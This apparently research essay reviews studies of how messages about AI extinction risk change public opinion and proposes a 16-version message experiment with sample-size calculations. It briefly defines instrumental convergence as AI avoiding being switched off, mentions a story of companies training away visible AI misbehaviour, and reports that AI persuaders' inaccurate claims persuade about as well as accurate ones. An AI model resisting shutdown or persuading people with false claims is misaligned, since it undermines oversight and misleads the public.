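Field also suggests that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead people to read about AI safety. At Harvard, familiarity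 was not significantly related to the estimates people gave before the event.

The experts' comments are more informative than the average changes. One called the reading "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph. A third, asked about misconceptions, said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI destroying humanity. That person already distrusts the companies, so more evidence of their bad conduct wouldn't necessarily make extinction seem more likely.

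### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Before-and-after studies of this subject go back to at least 2023, when the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, questioned American and Dutch audiences before and after showing them media items about AI extinction risk. Noah Wilson used a quicker method in the pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts, then asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation.

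Wilson's 100 readers spent about three minutes on the text. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and about 80% more support for regulation. In the main AI Impacts round, only 20% of people raised their estimates. The studies used different texts and asked about different things, but much of the gap probably comes from Wilson's method. People who are asked whether a warning they just read made them more concerned can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. In addition, 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and relatives.

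Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so comparing them is fairer than taking the 79% at face value. The texts covered experts' views, AI's tendency to interpret goals literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about humanity gradually losing control. The story had the highest average scores for both concern and support for regulation, and the text on literal goals had the lowest. The story is the closest of the four to a recklessness framing, because its companies keep training away visible misbehavior and continuing under competitive pressure.

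The differences weren't statistically significant, however (p = 0.18 for concern and p = 0.40 for regulation). Wilson still reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on an effect size called Cohen's f, which was 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation. Wilson treats these figures as evidence that reading the texts changed people's minds, but here Cohen's f measures how much the four texts' average scores differed from each other. If all four texts had made everyone far more worried by the same amount, f would be close to zero.

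Even if all four groups read identical texts, f would rarely be zero, because small groups differ by chance. With 100 people in four groups, it would typically be about √(3/96) = 0.18. The pilot's f is almost exactly that for regulation and not far above it for concern, so the pilot gives campaigners little reason to choose the story over the experts.

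## Why the studies are hard to compare and what a direct test needs

Wilson couldn't have said why one text did better than another even with 1,000 readers instead of 100, because a story, an analogy and a summary of expert opinion differ in almost every way. Researchers who study political advertising have the same problem, but their much larger collections of experiments give a good idea of what a direct test of the framings would require.

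### Limits that all the designs share

Most messages differ in several ways at once. For example, every August group heard the whole script from Engagious, so nobody knows whether it would have worked as well without the part about data centers.

Researchers also use one message to represent a whole framing. Field chose an excerpt from Aschenbrenner to represent vivid scenarios of the near future. Experts who dislike that excerpt may dislike Aschenbrenner's writing rather than the framing.

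The studies also measured different outcomes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares asked for a probability, while Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI is capable of, and Battiston and colleagues asked about petitions. There is no way to convert a 6-point rise in an estimated probability into a willingness to sign a petition.

Many sponsors would like a particular result. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization, and that they "validate these findings" with a message test. People who set out to validate a conclusion may unknowingly put less care into writing the messages they expect to lose.

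Like Bryson Gillette, most of the researchers questioned Americans. Diffusion surveyed Britons, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries. Participants chose between packages of AI rules with randomly varied features. People in all seven countries preferred safety to innovation, so Americans may not be unusual in this respect. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. This casts some doubt on the assumption that distrust of AI companies turns into support for laws, although the experiment didn't test a message about the companies' conduct.

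Events can change an audience between two studies. Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers found that a message appealing to reciprocity made people more willing to follow health guidelines. When they repeated the study about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* suggests that either the first result was a fluke or Americans had made up their minds in the meantime. If an AI message test from 2025 and one from late 2026 give different results, the same two explanations are possible.

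### How much messages differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomised experiments that American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 video advertisements supporting Democratic candidates or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how they would vote. The researchers had access to every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide the failures.

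They estimated the average effect of an ad and how much the ads' true effects varied around that average, after removing the variation due to chance. The figures are in percentage points, and "downballot" means races below the presidency:

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

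(The article's text gives 1.5 for the first standard deviation, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

The ads' effects differed very little in absolute terms, but their standard deviation was about half the average effect, so ads 50% more effective than average were common. If messages about AI vary in the same proportion and the average one raises support for a pause by 4 points, most will raise it by 2 to 6 points.

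Messages about policies can have much larger effects than messages about candidates, whom voters already know. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 points. But a large average effect doesn't guarantee large differences between messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 tried to persuade people about immigration or schools in four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a conversation full of arguments, and a conversation that drew out the reader's own reasons for changing position. All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The study could have detected a difference of 2 points, but it found no clear advantage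 for tailoring or conversation.

General rules don't reliably predict the best message. Many theories hold that anger persuades, for instance, and consent and recklessness messages invite anger. But when Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code campaign ads for anger, enthusiasm, testimonials, new facts and other features, only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent and significant result across elections: pushier ads improved people's opinion of a candidate more, though they didn't win more votes. The main features together explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

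A persuasion technique that works in one setting may not work as well in a very similar one. Earlier research had found that chatbots persuade best when told to provide plenty of information. When Chen and colleagues gave that instruction to four newer models, three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. A consent framing that does best in one test could also do worse than other framings in a test that uses a different script or speaker, or runs in a different month.

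### Whether pretests find the best message

Campaigns often pretest messages by asking people how persuasive each one is, as in dial tests and MaxDiff. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that earlier research rarely found a correlation between perceived and actual effectiveness. In the Covid research, too, people rated several messages above a standard health notice, but across three experiments none of the four chosen for further testing consistently did more than the notice to change what people intended to do.

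Professional judgment isn't a reliable substitute for testing. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, in which political practitioners predicted the effects no better than laypeople did. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, by contrast, academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated them.

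Randomised pretests do better. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. So a campaigner could reasonably use focus groups and MaxDiff to collect candidate messages, then choose among them with a randomised experiment shortly before the campaign.

Survey experiments exaggerate the effect ads have outside the survey, where people skip ads and forget them before they vote. For the 2020 downballot races, the researchers estimated an average effect of 1.51 points in the survey and about a hundredth of that, 0.015 points, in the field. They assume that every ad's effect shrinks in the same proportion, which would make the best ad in the survey also the best in the field, but nobody seems to have tested this assumption.

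### Fading and opposition

Most persuasion fades within months. Chen and colleagues questioned people again five weeks after they watched a three-minute video about immigration or discussed the subject with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a follow-up after one month. The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), took place five to ten months after people had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader.

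| Study | Source of persuasion | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Video | 0.349 on a five-point scale | 0.196 after five weeks | 56% |
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 after five weeks | 57% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Chatbot | Not comparable | After one month | 36–42% |
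| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after a median of ten months | 5% |

A fair guess is that half of a message's initial effect remains after a month. But participants in the studies behind that estimate spent minutes on a video or a conversation, and the effect of a four-sentence message about AI may fade faster. Some messages may also start weaker but last longer, so the message with the largest effect on the first day may not have the largest effect a month later.

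Opponents will reply to campaigners' messages. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review that pools many experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. An opponent who shows that a pause in AI development is unenforceable might therefore cancel a campaigner's gains. According to the review, the available studies can't show what happens when several messages compete in real life.

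Framings may also differ in how well they hold up against counterarguments. The reply that AI could cure diseases directly counters an expected-value argument, but it is a weaker answer to a consent argument, since people can want the cure and still want a say in whether to take the risk.

### Sixteen versions of one message

A direct test would vary four ingredients independently: whether the message names companies as taking the gamble, mentions the public's lack of say, gives a probability, and counts future generations. Each ingredient is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. Every version could open with "Experts warn that advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth" and close with "Governments should halt its development". A neutral sentence replaces each missing ingredient, so that the fuller versions aren't also much longer:

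| Ingredient | Sentence when it is in | Sentence when it is out |
|---|---|---|
| Company gamble | "AI companies know this and are taking the gamble anyway." | "Advanced AI can carry out many different tasks." |
| No say | "Nobody asked you or the rest of the public to accept the danger." | "You may have seen news reports about this subject." |
| Probability | "The typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5%." | "AI researchers have discussed the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster for years." |
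| Future generations | "The generations who would have followed us would never be born." | "The danger applies to people in every country." |

The version with only "no say" is a nearly pure consent message, and the version with only the company gamble is a recklessness message. The version with a probability and future generations is an expected-value message, though a stricter one would also multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake. Testing fairness would need a fifth ingredient, such as "a few investors would keep the profits", which would double the number of versions to 32.

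Each version needs several messages, because one may be unusually well or badly written. Suppose the average message raises support by 3 points and wordings vary by half that, 1.5 points, as the campaign ads did. With one message per framing, luck in the wording could separate two equally good framings by up to

1.96 × 1.5 × √2 = 4.2 points

in 95 of 100 tests, however many people took part. With five messages per version, a comparison between four versions and four others has 20 messages on each side, and the figure falls to 1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/20) = 0.9 points. That means writing 80 messages. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4 to give each person slightly different wording with the same content and tone, and researchers could do the same here if they checked the facts. The probability messages should also quote more than one figure, since 5% may lower the estimates of readers who started higher.

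A no-message group would read an unrelated text of the same length and answer the same kind of comprehension questions, so that boredom affects all groups equally. A coin toss would then decide whether each participant, including those in the no-message group, also reads an opposing message. The opposing messages should vary too, because if they all attacked the probability, for example, the test would be unfair to the versions that state a probability.

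Everyone would then say whether they support a specified pause, with slowing down as another option, and answer again a month later. They should also get the chance to take a real action, because stated support may be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Conversations in the second study raised signing by 19.7 points. But how much an approach raised support was only weakly related to how much it raised signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting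 signatures.

These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. The 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is possible. Hewitt and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the messages that persuade best in surveys tend to be the best at changing behavior. This disagreement is a good reason to measure both attitudes and behavior. In the petition studies, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. One framing could therefore be best for persuading sceptics and another for recruiting activists.

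### How many people it takes

The test should have 80% power, meaning that if a difference of the chosen size exists, the test has an 80% chance of finding it. The significance level should be the usual 5%. To tell a share p₁ from a share p₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 60% and 63% support:

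7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2331) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,100 people per group.

For ratings on a scale, the number of people needed per group is n = 2 × 7.84 / d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples that to about 6,270. If two framings differ by one percentage point, 60% against 61%, the test needs about 37,500 people per group.

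By this standard, the experiments on AI messages are small. The last column of this table comes from the same formula, with the groups' approximate sizes:

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference with 80% power (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues, pessimistic statement and control | 2,650 and 3,304 | 0.07 |
| Stories about individuals and statistics | 900 | 0.13 |
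| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | 750 | 0.14 |
| Fear and hope articles | 300 | 0.23 |
| FrameWorks Institute | 225 | 0.26 |
| AI Impacts, main round | 45 | 0.59 |
| Field | 22 | 0.84 |

Some of these researchers asked people's views both before and after the message, so they can detect smaller differences than the table suggests. Even so, only the experiment by Battiston and colleagues had more than 1,570 people per group, and it was about jobs.

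The 16-version design uses readers efficiently because each one helps test all four ingredients. Half of the readers see the sentence about the public's lack of say and half don't, and the other three ingredients are split the same way. About 8,200 readers, or 515 per version, would be enough to show whether each ingredient adds 3 points on average.

Campaigners also want to know whether one ingredient works better than another. To test consent against probability, researchers would compare the quarter of readers who see the "no say" sentence but no probability with the quarter who see a probability but not the "no say" sentence. Each quarter needs 4,100 readers, so the whole test needs 16,400. Testing whether the "no say" sentence works 3 points better when the message also blames companies would take about 33,000 readers, and comparing any two of the 16 versions directly would take 66,000.

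A sensible test might have 16,400 people who read a message and 4,100 who read none, or 20,500 in all. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of ad testing at $2.50 per person, so this test would cost about $51,000, roughly what campaigns paid to produce three or four ads. Follow-up surveys would add to that.

If researchers measured support a few days before the test and the earlier answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, they could adjust for people's starting views and cut the required sample by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). They could spend the savings on the harder comparisons:

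- Among the half who read an opposing message, 20,500 people are enough to detect a difference of about 4 points between consent and probability, but not 3.
- If 3% of one group sign a real petition and 4% of another, detecting the difference takes about 5,300 people per group.
- If half of a 3-point difference remains after a month, detecting it takes about 16,600 people per group. Chen and colleagues got 3,412 of their 5,198 participants to return after five weeks, and at that rate about 25,300 people per group would have to start.

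The test could therefore show fairly well which ingredients have an immediate effect, but after a month it could probably show only whether the messages as a whole still had one. The researchers should register one main comparison in advance and publish the result whatever it is, so that they don't pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. Preferably, the sponsor should not be campaigning for any of the framings.

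### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

Suppose the test finds that the message "nobody asked you" raises support for a pause by 5 points and that a message giving the probability of extinction raises it by 1. That result would give campaigners a good reason to talk about consent, but it would not make the consent argument any sounder.

People can be poor judges of what persuades them. In the conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that the other side had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A campaigner who kept only the most persuasive messages could end up with false ones unintentionally. For example, "Experts put the chance of extinction at 5%" is shorter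 than an accurate version and might do better in a test, but it misreports the survey, because the researchers' 5% also covers permanent disempowerment.

A message can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. "The companies never asked you" is true of almost every new product, including harmless ones. It is a serious complaint only if the danger is more than negligible and people have a right to a say in it. Researchers could check whether readers respond to those conditions by attaching the same sentence to a technology that everyone regards as safe, such as a new spell-checker. If it raised opposition to the spell-checker as much as to superintelligence, it would be persuading people for a poor reason.

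"80 million expected deaths" has the opposite problem, because the arithmetic can be correct while readers mistake it for a forecast that 80 million people will die. A study can check for this by asking readers what the number means. Even when readers understand the number, their reaction to it doesn't show whether the calculation is correct or counts AI's benefits fairly.

A message test can show whether people understood a message, whether it left them with false beliefs, and whether its effect lasts after they hear the best available reply. It can't show how likely extinction is, whether executives believe they are gambling with everyone's lives, or whether a life that never begins is a loss. Those questions require, respectively, evidence about AI, evidence about the companies, and moral argument.

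Consent is a partial exception, because what the public would agree to is a fact about public opinion. If most people understood the danger and accepted it for the sake of the benefits, the complaint that companies are acting against the public's wishes would be much weaker, although those who refused could still object. Support measured straight after a one-sided message is weak evidence of what people would accept. Answers from participants who had read the best case on each side would be much better evidence, even if every framing then looked less persuasive.
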